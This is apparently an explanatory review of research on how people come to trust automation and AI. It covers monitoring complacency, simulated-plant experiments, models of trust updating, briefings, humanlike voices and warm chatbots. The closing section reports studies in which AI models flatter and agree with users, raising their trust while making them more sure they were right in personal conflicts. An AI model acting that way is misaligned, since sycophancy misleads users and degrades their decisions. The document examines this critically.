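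Trust explained only 10.7% of the variance in students' intention to use ChatGPT and 15.7% of the variance in the bank employees' intention. Intending to use a system also differs from using it and from relying on its answers. The bank employees could not have used ChatGPT for tasks at work, however strongly they intended to. The bookkeeper may intend to open the friendly assistant every day and still check each figure it gives her.

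### Do trusting people check less?

People who readily trust machines seem likely to monitor them less carefully. Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman developed the Complacency-Potential Rating Scale to measure this risk, using answers from 139 students and then another 175. According to Gawron, one of its 20 items is the statement that people save time by using cash machines instead of bank tellers.

*Individual Differences in Monitoring Failures of Automation* (Singh and colleagues, 1993) then used the scale in an experiment. Twenty-four nonpilots performed a simulated flight task, tracking a target and managing fuel by hand while an automated system checked for malfunctions. They had to catch any it missed. The automation's reliability either stayed constant or varied over time. People caught fewer of its failures when reliability was constant, presumably because steady performance gave them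 less reason to keep looking. Having other work to do also affects detection. In a related study, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) found that people detected failures very efficiently when monitoring was their only task.

Lee and See highlight a counterintuitive result: when the automation's reliability was constant, people with high complacency scores detected 53.4% of its failures, while those with low scores detected only 18.7%. They tentatively suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to what a machine can do, just as trusting people were better at judging the trustworthiness of others. They also cite studies in which some people's trust changed substantially with an automated system's capability, while other people's barely changed.

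The 53.4% and 18.7% figures come from the condition in which the automation's reliability did not change. People with a high propensity to trust may have judged that fixed level more accurately, but the result can't show that their propensity helps them adjust their trust correctly when a system improves or gets worse.

Singh and colleagues concluded the opposite from their experiment, that complacency potential has a modest relationship with poor monitoring. Among the high scorers, it correlated at −.42 with the detection of failures. Both results can be true of the same data if high scorers did better than low scorers as a group, but those with the highest scores did worse than the other high scorers. With only 24 participants, neither result is secure. If half of them were high scorers, the 95% confidence interval for that correlation would run from about −.80 to .20.

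In a later experiment by Prinzel and colleagues, which Gawron describes, forty students monitored an automated system while managing fuel and tracking a target by hand. As one would expect, those with above-average complacency scores did worse at monitoring. But they also did worse at tracking, which was not automated. Complacency scores correlated at .71 with scores on a questionnaire about everyday lapses, such as failing to notice signposts, and at .60 with proneness to boredom. The high scorers may have missed failures because they were generally inattentive, regardless of what they thought of the automation.

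The scale's items may explain some of the confusion, because a person can agree that cash machines save time and still count the notes. The bookkeeper's employer would learn more about whether she would catch a wrong tax rate by slipping a few into her work than by asking her opinion of machines.

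## Experiments on how trust is learned, from use and from instruction

To study how a machine's errors change people's trust, an experimenter has to control when the errors happen. Neville Moray did this with Bonnie Muir, and later with John Lee, using a simulated milk pasteurisation plant. Much of what researchers believe about how people learn to trust machines comes from these experiments.

### The pasteurisation plant

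Raw milk flows from a vat through a pump to a heater. Milk that leaves the heater at between 70 and 85°C counts as pasteurised. Hotter milk burns and goes to waste, while cooler milk returns to the vat. The operator tries to pasteurise as much milk as possible without letting the vat run dry, and can set the pump's rate by hand or leave it on automatic. After each run, the operator rates the pump on several scales, including one for trust.

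*A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control* (Jieun Lee, 2020) describes this set-up, which copies Muir and Moray's. In the version by John Lee, a different researcher, operators could set two pumps and a heater individually to automatic or manual, according to *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021).

In 1992 Lee and Moray introduced faults into the plant and followed operators' trust from run to run. Trust was lowest when a fault first appeared. It then partly recovered even if the fault continued, but it didn't return to its earlier level. Operators may have learned to work around a continuing fault. In his thesis, *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (1992), John Lee adds that a fault affected trust over several trials, whether the fault was brief or lasting. A single measurement of trust after a fault will therefore depend on how long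 the experimenter waits to take it.

### Trust minus self-confidence

Lee and Moray's 1994 work compares operators' trust in a plant's automatic controller with their confidence in running the plant manually, because an operator who distrusts the controller still has to decide whether they could do better by hand. Operators tend to use the controller when their trust in it exceeds their self-confidence, and to take over when their self-confidence is higher.

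Suppose a bookkeeper's trust in an AI assistant is 80 out of 100 for domestic sales tax and 60 for imports. Her confidence in working out the tax herself is 90 for domestic sales and 30 for imports. Her trust minus her self-confidence is −10 for domestic sales and +30 for imports, so she does the domestic sales herself and gives the imports to the assistant, even though she trusts it less on imports.

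John Lee tested this idea with a time-series model, which uses the history of an operator's ratings to predict what they will do next. Trust, self-confidence and each operator's bias together accounted for 60.9% to 86.5% of the variance in the use of the three automatic controllers. Lee and See's range for operators' reliance apparently comes from this result, so it doesn't measure the effect of trust alone. In another of Lee's experiments, operators' individual biases corresponded to their general attitudes towards automation. This is some evidence that the tendencies people report on questionnaires affect what they do, at least with simulated pumps.

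Jieun Lee's experiments show that trust ratings may be a poor guide to use. Two groups of Japanese students gave the pump an average trust rating of about 79 out of 100, but the first group used its automatic mode about 64% of the time and the second, all engineering students, only 27%. These averages hide all-or-nothing choices by individual students. When the pump and its display both worked perfectly, the second group's figures were consistent with three students always using the automatic mode and seven never using it.

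With only nine people in one analysis and ten in the other, chance could have produced much of that difference. The thesis also compares both groups with Muir and Moray's operators and concludes that people now use automation more than they did at the time of that study. But the tests apparently compare averages for the nine versions of the plant rather than individual people, which makes the differences look far more certain than they are. One test yields a standardised effect of 23.67, whereas researchers usually call 0.8 large.

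Self-confidence might explain why the two groups behaved differently, but the thesis measured it only in the second group. In that group's main sessions, its correlation with trust was .59, presumably because people who were learning to run the plant gained confidence in both the pump and themselves. If practice raises trust and self-confidence together, the difference between them can stay the same, and the operator will then behave as before.

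### Does faith come first?

Muir and Moray tested Muir's theory that trust moves in stages from predictability to dependability to faith. They asked operators how predictable the pump's behaviour was from moment to moment, and had them rate how far they could count on it to do its job (dependability) and how well they thought it would cope with other situations in the future (faith).

At several points in the experiment, Muir and Moray checked which of these ratings best predicted operators' overall trust. Faith was the best predictor at first, then dependability, and finally predictability, which was the reverse of what the researchers had expected.

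Early on, operators who had more faith in the pump than others also tended to trust it more, but the result doesn't mean that operators began with a lot of faith. The link between faith and trust makes sense if operators had to go by general expectations until they had seen enough of the pump to find it predictable.

Muir and Moray also found that operators' trust depended mainly on how competent they thought the pump was, and that any sign of incompetence reduced it. Operators used automation they trusted and did the task by hand when they distrusted it. The more they trusted it, the less they monitored it. John Lee similarly found that operators watched untrusted controllers more often.

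Later researchers cited the faith-first finding widely, but it has not held up well. In Lee, Yamani and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting human-machine trust*, Jieun Lee and co-workers report an attempt to repeat it. Twelve male students trained on the plant and then worked with nine versions of it. The pump either delivered the rate they asked for, delivered 10% too much, or varied at random, and the display was accurate, 10% too high or randomly wrong. Three students let the vat run dry, which left nine for the analysis. This is how much of the variance in their overall trust each rating accounted for:

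| When they rated the pump | Predictability | Dependability | Faith |
|---|---|---|---|
| After first using the automatic mode | 42% | 90% | 45% |
| After the first training session | 83% | 92% | 69% |
| After the last training session | 42% | 86% | 26% |
| After the test with no errors | 69% | 90% | 52% |

Dependability was the best predictor every time. Lee and colleagues take this to mean that dependability shapes people's trust from start to finish. A simpler explanation is that the dependability question, "To what extent can you count on the pump to do its job?", is almost the same as the trust question, "To what extent do you trust the pump?" People who gave similar answers to both may have been stating the same opinion twice.

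The experiment with engineering students gave a third pattern. Dependability was the best predictor at three of the four points, but faith was the best after the last training session, which fits Muir and Moray's theory of how trust develops but not their own data. With ten people and three closely related ratings, the order could easily change if one person answered differently. None of these experiments establishes a fixed sequence. Their method compares different people at one moment, so on its own it can show what distinguishes those who trust the pump more, but not which stages any of them went through.

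The first repeat also suggests that people's trust depends on which errors they can see. When the display varied at random, average trust fell from 83 to 75. When the pump delivered 10% too much, the share of milk that operators successfully pasteurised fell from about 95% to 91%, but their trust fell by only about four points, which was not statistically significant. Operators could mistake a pump that always ran slightly fast for a normal one, whereas the random changes on the display were hard to miss.

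### A rule for updating trust

Researchers have since tried to describe how trust changes after each success or failure. One popular rule represents a person's trust by two numbers, *a* and *b*, which act as running totals of good and bad experiences. Trust is the mean of what statisticians call a Beta distribution:

trust = *a* / (*a* + *b*)

The person adds 1 to *a* after each success and 1 to *b* after each failure. The starting values represent what the person expected before using the system, and larger starting values mean it takes more evidence to change their mind.

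Suppose two colleagues try the same assistant. Amir expects it to be good and starts with *a* = 8 and *b* = 2, so his trust is 8/10, or 0.80. Beth is sceptical and starts with *a* = 4 and *b* = 6, so hers is 0.40. The assistant then gets 15 answers right and 5 wrong. Amir's totals are now 23 and 7, so his trust is 23/30, or 0.77. Beth's are 19 and 11, so hers is 0.63. The gap between them has shrunk from 40 points to 13 without their talking to each other.

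*Toward quantifying trust dynamics* describes a common finding that a failure reduces trust more than a success increases it. The rule can include this by giving failures a larger weight. If each failure counts double, the same 20 answers leave Amir at 23/35, or 0.66, and Beth at 19/35, or 0.54. The table extends both cases to 200 answers, still with 75% right.

| Answers so far | Amir, equal weights | Beth, equal weights | Amir, failures double | Beth, failures double |
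|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| 20 | 0.77 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.54 |
| 200 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.59 |

If successes and failures count equally, both approach 0.75, the assistant's real accuracy. If failures count double, both approach 0.60. They still end up agreeing, so experience can correct a mistaken first impression. But both now trust the assistant too little, and further use won't correct this because the bias is in how they learn.

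Affective trust could fit into this rule in two ways. If a friendly greeting only raises someone's starting trust, as it did for Amir, its effect will fade as the answers come in. If liking the assistant also makes them excuse half its failures, their trust will approach 0.86 and stay there. No experiment described here tests which happens, but the difference matters a great deal for a system that people use every day.

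Under this rule, trust also becomes harder to change as answers accumulate. Amir's first failure would have reduced his trust from 0.80 to 0.73, but after 200 answers another failure reduces it by less than 0.005. This is sensible if the assistant stays the same. But suppose an update makes it much worse, and it gets only 8 of the next 20 answers right. If every answer counts equally, Amir's trust is still 0.72, because the 200 old answers outweigh the 20 new ones. A person who knew about the update would do better to give the old answers less weight.

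People can count only the failures they notice. The friendly tax assistant gets 70 answers in 100 right, but if its user spots only 10 of the 30 errors, she counts 90 successes and 10 failures. If she started as sceptical as Beth, her trust will rise from 0.40 to 0.85, well above the assistant's true accuracy of 0.70, even though she reasons correctly from what she noticed. In the experiments, participants usually learn at once whether the machine was right, so they can learn how far to trust it more accurately than people often can in an office.

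### Oscillators and disbelievers

Chung and Yang (2024), in *Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics*, tested the rule on 130 people with an average age of about 23. Each participant used a joystick to keep a drifting circle on target while checking drone photographs for a human figure. Each task had its own display, and participants could see only one at a time. An automated detector announced "Danger" or "Clear" at the start of each of 100 ten-second trials, and it was right 62% to 70% of the time, depending on the group. After each trial, participants learned whether the detector had been right and rated their trust in it from 0 to 1.

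Chung and Yang fitted the rule's starting value and its weights for success and failure separately for each person. They then sorted people by how much they trusted the detector and how far their ratings departed from the rule's predictions.

| Type | People | Typical prediction error | Weight of a success | Weight of a failure | Trials in which they followed the detector without checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
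| Bayesian decision makers | 91 | 0.06 | 2.21 | 1.88 | 42% |
| Disbelievers | 25 | 0.06 | 0.43 | 6.48 | 18% |
| Oscillators | 14 | 0.24 | 0.04 | 0.07 | 40% |

The oscillators' trust swung widely, and the rule predicted it badly. The disbelievers' trust was very low throughout, but the rule described it almost as well as it described the majority's. The disbelievers differed from the majority in starting with little trust and in giving a failure about 15 times the weight of a success.

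These weights also suggest that a minority who react strongly to errors can make trust look easier to lose than to gain across a whole sample. The average weight across all 130 people was 2.57 for a failure and 1.64 for a success, but the 25 disbelievers account for nearly half of the total weight on failures. In the largest group, a success had slightly more weight than a failure. These are averages of fitted values, so they don't describe every member of a group.

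The disbelievers' caution was a form of disuse, because they checked the photographs so often that they neglected the joystick task. They checked in 78% of trials, compared with 51% for the majority. Their total score averaged 963 points, against 1,082 for the majority, and their scores for detecting threats were not significantly better.

Whether they were wrong to distrust the detector is harder to say, because its two messages were not equally reliable. In the 62% condition, it announced "Danger" 44 times and was right 8 times. It announced "Clear" 56 times and was right 54 times. A well-calibrated person would have distrusted the alarm and trusted the all-clear, but the experiment gave them a single scale for both. (The ends of the scale were "I don't trust the detector at all" and "I absolutely trust the detector", so a rating of 0.62 wouldn't necessarily have meant that someone thought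 it was right 62% of the time.)

Earlier studies had found the same three types with detectors that were right 70% to 90% of the time, which suggests that the types aren't specific to this experiment. It is less clear whether they can be identified in advance. Chung and Yang compared the groups on 28 personal characteristics and found differences on seven. For example, disbelievers expected less benefit from automated systems, and oscillators reported more positive moods. A model using these seven characteristics predicted people's types with 70% accuracy, but guessing "majority" for everyone would have been just as accurate, since 91 of the 130 people belonged to that group. Unlike that guess, the model correctly identified some disbelievers and oscillators, but it isn't yet accurate enough to decide how a system should treat a new user.

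### What people learn from being told

People don't have to discover every fault for themselves. To study knowledge-based trust, experimenters give people different information about the same machine.

Dzindolet and colleagues (2003) studied trust in an automated aid for a military decision task. At first, people considered the aid trustworthy. After seeing it make mistakes, they distrusted it even when it was reliable, unless the experimenters had explained why it might err. The explanation increased trust and reliance even when the aid didn't deserve them. Apparently, having a reason for the errors reassured people, but they didn't use it to judge how serious the errors were.

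Driving simulators give a more realistic test. In experiments that Jieun Lee cites, Kraus and colleagues (2019) had people ride in a simulated self-driving car and play a game on a tablet while it drove. After each time the car overtook another, they rated their trust from 1 to 7. Among 16 people whose car suddenly malfunctioned and stopped at the roadside, average trust fell from 5.69 to 5.06, then recovered to 5.74 after one more trouble-free stretch. By the end of the automated drive, they trusted the car about as much as 15 others who had seen no malfunction.

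Kraus and colleagues then varied what people knew beforehand. Some heard only that the car would activate a safe mode if it malfunctioned. Others also learned why this might happen: large white surfaces, such as the side of a lorry, could confuse the sensors. They practised with a malfunction too, so they knew what the safe mode was like. Among people who later experienced a malfunction on the road, the results were as follows:

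| What they knew beforehand | People | Trust before | Just after | After more driving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only that a safe mode existed | 11 | 5.60 | 5.13 | 5.55 |
| Causes and practice with a malfunction | 12 | 5.75 | 5.67 | 5.83 |

Trust barely changed among the participants who were given more information. Hearing about the car's weaknesses also didn't significantly lower people's initial trust, which should encourage companies that worry about admitting faults. But the groups were small. The analysis also found a significant dip in trust in one group and none in the other, which is weaker evidence than a direct test of the difference between them. The better-informed participants had also experienced a malfunction during practice, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the explanation from that of the practice.

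It is also uncertain whether this information made anyone's trust more accurate, because it kept trust steady, and steady trust is well calibrated only if its level was right to begin with. In the simulator, the fault led to a stop at the roadside, which did little harm. If it had caused a collision, a driver whose trust stayed at 5.67 would have learned too little from it.

Instruction can also make people careless without making the system any safer. In a study by Körber and colleagues (2018), which Jieun Lee also describes, drivers whose introduction to an automated driving system encouraged trust paid less attention than drivers in the other group.

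Lee and See define two properties of trust that help in judging such briefings. Resolution is how much a person's trust changes when a system's capability changes. A person who rates their trust in an excellent aid at 80 and in a poor one at 78 has low resolution. Specificity is how much a person's trust differs between parts or functions of a system, such as an alarm and an all-clear. A briefing that raises trust in good and bad aids alike, as in Dzindolet and colleagues' study, doesn't improve resolution. If a briefing explains that a car's sensors have trouble with white lorries, it could improve specificity, because the driver can watch more closely near lorries. Kraus and colleagues measured trust in the car as a whole, so their results don't show whether any driver did this.

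A briefing calibrates trust when people can use it to decide where to rely on the system and where to check. Suppose the friendly assistant gives 80 answers on domestic sales, of which 64 are right, and 20 on imports, of which only 6 are right. The bookkeeper has time to check 20 answers and will find any error in those she checks. If a help page warns that the assistant is weak on imports, she can check all 20 import answers and catch 14 errors. If it warns only that "AI can make mistakes", she trusts every answer less but has no reason to check one over another, and checking 20 at random will catch about 6 errors. If it says that experts designed the assistant with care, she trusts every answer more and may check none.

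A specific warning has to be true and up to date. If the company improves the import answers but forgets to update the help page, she will waste time checking them and miss errors elsewhere. Briefings differ from explanations or confidence scores that accompany each answer, because those can draw attention to a particular mistake.

### Pooling the experiments

A single experiment with a dozen operators can easily mislead, so researchers combine experiments in meta-analyses. *A Meta-Analysis of Factors Influencing the Development of Trust in Automation* (Schaefer and colleagues, 2016) combined 164 comparisons between groups from 30 studies and 63 correlations from 16 studies.

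| Type of factor | Average difference between groups | Average correlation with trust |
|---|---|---|
| All factors | 0.48 | .34 |
| Factors in the automation | 0.53 | .41 |
| Factors in the person | 0.49 | .16 |

The differences are measured in standard deviations. If trust ratings follow a bell curve, a difference of 0.48 means the average person in the higher-trust group trusts the machine more than about 68% of the people in the other group do. Schaefer and colleagues found too few studies to estimate the effect of the environment, such as the kind of task or the risk involved.

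Trust correlates much more strongly with factors in the automation (.41, or about 17% of the variance in trust) than with factors in the person using it (.16, or less than 3%). But when researchers compared groups, factors in the person had nearly as large an effect as factors in the automation. The correlations and group comparisons draw on different sets of results and may cover different factors, so they don't have to agree. Citing only the correlations would make the automation's greater influence look better established than it is.

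Effect sizes also depend on how much the experimenters varied each factor. Comparing an aid that is right 60% of the time with one that is right 95% of the time will make reliability look very important, whereas comparing 85% with 90% may make it look trivial. An average of many such comparisons doesn't show how much a particular improvement would affect trust in a particular system. The 164 comparisons also come from only 30 studies, so they provide less independent evidence than their number suggests.

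More fundamentally, this kind of average measures what raises trust, which may not be what makes trust accurate. A factor that raises everyone's trust by half a standard deviation helps people who distrust a good system and endangers people who overtrust a bad one, but the averages would look the same in both cases.

Kaplan and colleagues (2023) later carried out a meta-analysis of trust in AI specifically, covering chatbots, robots, automated vehicles and plain algorithms. They found that people's trust depended on how reliable an AI system was and how human it seemed.

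## Experiments on feeling: warmth, human likeness and agreement

People may trust a friendly machine more because they like it, or because they have seen it work well. To separate these explanations, experimenters change the machine's manner or the user's mood while trying to keep the machine's performance the same. This is fairly easy with an automated aid whose errors the researchers set in advance, but harder with a chatbot, because an instruction to be warmer can also change what it says.

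### Mood and liking

In *Affective Processes in Human–Automation Interactions* (2011), Stephanie Merritt showed participants video clips chosen to put them in a good or bad mood, then had them search X-ray images of luggage with help from a fictitious automated weapon detector. The clips had nothing to do with the detector, so participants' moods were no evidence of how well it worked.

At five points in the task, Merritt measured how much people trusted the detector, liked it and relied on it, and how accurate they thought the detector and they themselves were. *Metrics for Explainable AI* (2018) lists the six statements in her trust scale. They include "I believe the system is a competent performer" and "I can depend on the system", so the scale mostly measures rational trust. Liking emerged as a separate factor.

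Happier people trusted and liked the detector more throughout the task. Early on, only liking significantly predicted reliance, but trust predicted it later. People's estimates of the detector's accuracy and their own accuracy had no significant direct effect on reliance at any point, though they could still have affected it through trust. Merritt changed people's moods but only measured their liking, so the evidence that liking leads to reliance is weaker than the evidence that mood affects trust.

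Two related studies give some support to the result for liking. In an experiment by Drzakowski, 253 undergraduates searched luggage images for guns and knives and could choose to use an automatic screener. Both their trust in the screener and their feelings towards it predicted whether they used it. In *Attitudinal predictors of relative reliance on human vs automated advisors* (2015), participants received advice from an automated aid and from what they believed was another person. Many ignored both advisors. Among those who took advice, people who liked the aid better than the person came to rely on it relatively more during the first half of the task. Later, neither liking nor trust predicted whose advice they preferred.

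The effect of mood is less certain. Shirase (2026), in *Emotional Tides in the Sea of Automation*, a dissertation that Merritt supervised, tried to induce happiness, interest, anger, sadness or fear before a similar X-ray task. Some of the emotions were successfully induced, but they had no significant relationship with trust in the aid or reliance on it. Propensity to trust strongly predicted people's initial trust. Liking the aid may still matter, because a mood left over from a film is different from a feeling about the machine.

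People may also have feelings about machines that they can't report. In *I Trust It, but I Don't Know Why*, Merritt, Heimbaugh and colleagues (2013) used an implicit association test, which infers attitudes from how quickly people sort words or pictures into paired categories. Someone with a favourable implicit attitude towards automation sorts faster when the same key is used for automation and pleasant things. Scores on this test did not correlate significantly with people's stated propensity to trust machines. When an automated aid's performance was ambiguous, both measures predicted trust, and their effects were additive.

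The researchers didn't change anyone's implicit attitude, so the study can't show that implicit attitudes caused the trust. It does give some reason to doubt people's explanations of their own trust.

### A car with a name and a voice

In *The Mind in the Machine* (2014), Waytz, Heafner and Epley put 100 people in a driving simulator. One group drove an ordinary car, a second had a car that controlled its own steering and speed, and a third had a comparable self-driving car with a name (Iris), a gender and a voice. The useful comparison is between the two self-driving cars, because the ordinary car also differed in what it could do.

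People trusted the named car more than the unnamed one, although its name and voice gave them no reason to think it drove better. The researchers used questionnaires, behaviour and physiological signs of stress, so the result doesn't depend only on what people said. Everyone also had an accident in the simulator that another driver caused, and people with the named car blamed their car less than people with the unnamed one did.

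Ella Glikson, writing for CREST, a British research centre on security threats, argues that this becomes dangerous when people can't judge a system's performance. Human likeness makes them like a system and expect more of it, regardless of what its algorithm can do. In several studies she cites, people trusted humanlike robots that were plainly performing badly, though she questions how much a robot's failure matters to someone in a laboratory.

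However, a humanlike voice can improve calibration if people can use it to judge the machine's reliability. *Meaningful Communication but not Superficial Anthropomorphism Facilitates Human-Automation Trust Calibration* compared three versions of an automated adviser called SAM. One spoke in a monotone, one had humanlike inflections that meant nothing, and one had inflections that helped people predict when SAM would fail.

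The researchers measured calibration with *d′*, which describes how well people distinguish good advice from bad. It is the difference between how often someone accepts correct advice and how often they accept wrong advice, after both rates are converted to positions on a bell curve. Someone who accepts 90% of each has a *d′* of 0, while someone who accepts 90% of the correct advice and 30% of the wrong advice has a *d′* of about 1.8.

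During the experiment, calibration improved for people who heard meaningful inflections but not for the others. A tax assistant that is often wrong about imports could help the bookkeeper decide what to check by sounding hesitant about them, but not by sounding equally warm about every figure.

### Trust after errors

*Almost Human* (de Visser et al., 2016) tested whether trust in humanlike machines is harder to lose. In three experiments, people received advice from a computer, an avatar or a human, and the advice gradually became less reliable. Trust fell less when the adviser was more humanlike, especially when people were more uncertain. The differences between advisers largely disappeared when the advisers made humanlike attempts to repair trust.

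The researchers call this slower loss of trust "resilience", and it is a benefit when a good system makes an isolated error and people would otherwise abandon it. But in these experiments the advice was getting worse, so people whose trust fell slowly were also slower to notice or accept that they should rely on it less.

This is close to what Lewis and Weigert predicted for trust based on feeling, but affection isn't the only explanation. People with the all-or-none beliefs of the perfect automation schema would judge a computer's error more harshly than a humanlike agent's, even if they liked the humanlike agent no better. To distinguish these explanations, researchers would have to measure both liking and the number of errors people expected.

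Human likeness could also make people trust a machine less. INSEAD Knowledge's *Could More Human-Like AI Undermine Trust?* describes a theoretical model in which people see humanlike AI as able to think, plan and choose. This may make it seem capable and benevolent, but people also fear betrayal more when the harm seems deliberate. A voice and a name could therefore reduce trust if that fear outweighs the better impression.

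The model has not yet been tested directly, and it doesn't necessarily conflict with the results of de Visser and colleagues. It concerns what people fear before they commit themselves, whereas the experiments tracked trust as advice got worse. Someone could hesitate longer before trusting a humanlike assistant and then be slower to stop trusting it. A wrong answer in a laboratory task may also be too trivial to feel like a betrayal.

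### How much trust does a warm chatbot gain?

The most detailed evidence on conversational AI comes from Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions*. They analysed 115 people who talked to a chatbot built on Google's Gemini 2.0 about biology, American history, a healthy lifestyle or relationships. For 58 of them, the researchers varied the chatbot's warmth and competence separately, instructing it to show a minimal, medium or maximal amount of each. For the other 57, they did the same with cognitive empathy (understanding another person's perspective) and affective empathy (sharing another person's feelings).

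Each person had two exchanges with each of the nine combinations, for a total of 2,070 exchanges. They rated the chatbot after every second exchange, so the analysis uses about half that many sets of ratings. They rated trust by answering a single question, "To what extent do you trust this AI?", on a scale from 1 to 7. They rated closeness by choosing the picture of overlapping circles that best represented their relationship with the AI.

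The table shows how many points each rating changed, on average, on these seven-point scales when the researchers raised a quality from its minimal to its maximal level.

| Quality that the researchers varied | Rating of that quality | Trust | Closeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competence | +2.97 | +2.31 | +0.41 |
| Warmth | +2.83 | +0.60 | +0.76 |
| Cognitive empathy | +0.31 | +0.50 | +0.24 |
| Affective empathy | +0.90 | No detectable effect | +0.27 |

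People noticed the changes in warmth and competence about equally, so the difference in their effects on trust is not just a matter of one change being more obvious. Competence raised trust nearly four times as much as warmth did. (The paper's standardised effects for competence, 0.62 and 0.72, look moderate, but they appear to come from dividing the test statistic by the square root of its degrees of freedom. Compared with the leftover variation in people's ratings, the effects are more than twice as large.)

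Warmth did create some trust, but nearly all of the gain came from moving from minimal to medium warmth, which added 0.54 points. Going from medium to maximal warmth made no detectable difference. Ordinary friendliness therefore seems to give a chatbot most of the trust it can gain from warmth.

Warmth may matter more in everyday use than these figures indicate. The chatbot's competence probably varied in ways people could see, such as how coherent its answers were. When users overlook most of an assistant's errors, as the bookkeeper may, its warmth will have more influence relative to its competence.

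The instructions also described competence as including "confidence" and warmth as including "trustworthiness". A chatbot told to be competent might therefore have sounded more confident without being right more often, and one told to be warm might have come across as trustworthy in ways that have little to do with friendliness. Kadambi and colleagues measured how competent the chatbot seemed but don't report how accurate its answers were. People's trust in the competent versions may therefore have been less rational than it looks.

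### Two kinds of empathy

Cognitive empathy may have increased trust by making the chatbot seem more competent. A chatbot that works out what someone is trying to do will usually give a more useful answer. Instructing the chatbot to show more cognitive empathy raised its perceived competence by 0.80 points but barely changed how well people thought it understood their perspective. Instructions to show affective empathy changed that second rating more, by 0.46 points.

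Affective empathy raised closeness and human likeness, but not trust, competence or usefulness. This fits the idea that people can feel closer to a chatbot without trusting it more. However, the result is better evidence against a large effect on trust than against a small one, which the experiment could easily have missed. Affective empathy raised perceived warmth by 1.31 points, compared with 2.83 for the warmth instructions. If trust rose in proportion to warmth, affective empathy would have added about 0.28 points, which an experiment with this much random variation would often fail to detect.

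Comparing conversation topics gives clearer evidence that people can feel closer to a chatbot without trusting it more. In the warmth and competence group, people who discussed relationships or their lifestyle felt closer to the chatbot (2.51) than those who discussed biology or history (1.68), but their trust did not differ significantly. Average closeness was low even on personal topics.

Kadambi and colleagues also found no sign that the effect of warmth on trust depended on competence, but in Shang and colleagues' experiment, warmth mattered mainly when the chatbot seemed incompetent. Each participant in Shang and colleagues' experiment saw only one combination of warmth and competence, while participants in Kadambi and colleagues' study tried all nine in succession. Comparing every combination may have led people to judge warmth and competence more separately.

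Kadambi and colleagues found that the effect of warmth on how humanlike the chatbot seemed did not vary significantly with its competence (*p* = .154). This result doesn't support the claim in their discussion that friendliness without competence made the chatbot seem less humanlike. They also suggest that people may have seen the friendly but less competent chatbot as sycophantic.

### When competence or reassurance fails to create closeness

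If affective trust grows out of rational trust, as McAllister expected among colleagues, making a machine more competent should eventually make people feel closer to it. *Trust Interplay* (Manor, Parush and Erel, 2025) tested this with a robot that looks like a desk lamp. Thirty students each solved 12 visual puzzles while the robot scanned the screen and pressed a button to give its own answer. The robot was always right for one group, usually wrong for another, and gave no answer for a third.

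Competence raised rational trust. Seven of the ten students with the accurate robot said they would trust its solution to a difficult task, compared with one of the ten with the inaccurate robot. But affective trust scores did not differ significantly between the groups, and only one student in the experiment said they would trust the robot to be there for them and support them when needed.

In an earlier study by Manor and co-workers, the same kind of robot raised both kinds of trust by moving in ways that suggested it was paying attention. Participants explained that an attentive robot was probably competent too. Feeling seems to have affected trust here by changing a belief. The researchers conclude that the influence runs mainly from affective behaviour to rational trust.

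The paper reports that competence accounted for only 0.4% of the variance in affective trust, and treats this as evidence that competence doesn't matter. But the reported test statistic implies about 4%, which a larger study might distinguish from chance. With ten people in each group, the experiment is too small to establish that competence has no effect on affective trust.

Kadambi and colleagues' results also suggest the opposite. Their competence instructions made the chatbot seem 0.86 points warmer, while their warmth instructions made it seem only 0.40 points more competent. A chatbot's competence partly consists of responding well to its user. A lamp that solves puzzles beside a student doesn't help the student, so the student has less reason to feel that it cares.

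Telling people that AI is on their side seems to have little effect. *Understanding affective trust in AI*, a dissertation from Oklahoma State University, defines affective trust as how comfortable people feel with an AI application. In surveys, however, people who saw an application as more benevolent felt more comfortable with it in 21 of 24 tests, after controlling for rational trust and familiarity.

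Two experiments then tested ways to use this link. In the first, some people read descriptions of ten applications as "augmented intelligence" that "collaborates with" a person, while others read about the same applications described as "artificial intelligence". The wording had no significant effect on perceived benevolence or affective trust. In the second, reading a message that the AI was intended for human welfare did not change how benevolent people thought it was.

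The second experiment therefore leaves open whether benevolence produces affective trust, because the message did not change people's opinion of the AI's benevolence. People may have discounted it as advertising. They can form an impression of a chatbot's warmth from its replies, but they have only its makers' word that the makers have good intentions.

A more effective way to raise trust may be to let users choose a chatbot's personality. Jayasiriwardene, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *From Fixed to Flexible*, gave 60 people a chatbot with sliders for eight personality traits, including "decency", "engagement" and "subservience". Participants valued the control, saw the chatbot as more humanlike and reported greater trust. It is hard to say whether their trust increased because they controlled the sliders or because they got a chatbot closer to their taste. Neither would have improved the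 chatbot's advice on the topics they discussed with it, such as stress and leadership.

### Agreement and flattery

A chatbot can also please users by agreeing with them, which researchers call sycophancy when it makes the chatbot's answers less accurate or its advice worse. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Cheng and colleagues found that 11 leading AI models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. They also ran two experiments with 1,604 participants, some of whom received sycophantic responses about conflicts with others, including real conflicts from their own lives. Those participants became more convinced that they were in the right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also trusted the sycophantic AI more, rated its responses as better and were more willing to use it again.

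Agreement can build affective trust because it is pleasant, but it can also mislead someone who is reasoning carefully. Suppose the bookkeeper answers 80% of tax questions correctly on her own, and judges an assistant by whether it agrees with her. An assistant that always agrees will seem right every time, although its real accuracy is only 80%. An independent assistant that is right 95% of the time, with errors unrelated to hers, will agree with her only about 76% of the time. She will wrongly conclude that the assistant that always agrees is much more accurate, because of how she checks the answers and regardless of how she feels about either assistant.

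If an AI agrees with a user who has a tax rate wrong, the user can catch the error by checking the official tables. Users have no such reference for an argument with a sister, which may be why flattery is especially hard to detect in advice about personal conflicts.

Agreeing with users can raise or lower their trust in a chatbot, depending on how friendly it is. In *Be Friendly, Not Friends* (2025), Sun and Wang assigned 224 people to a chatbot that was either more or less friendly and that either did or didn't adapt its opinions to theirs. Agreement made the less friendly chatbot seem more authentic and raised trust in it, but it made the friendlier chatbot seem less authentic and lowered trust. People may have suspected that a chatbot that was both friendly and agreeable would say anything to please them.

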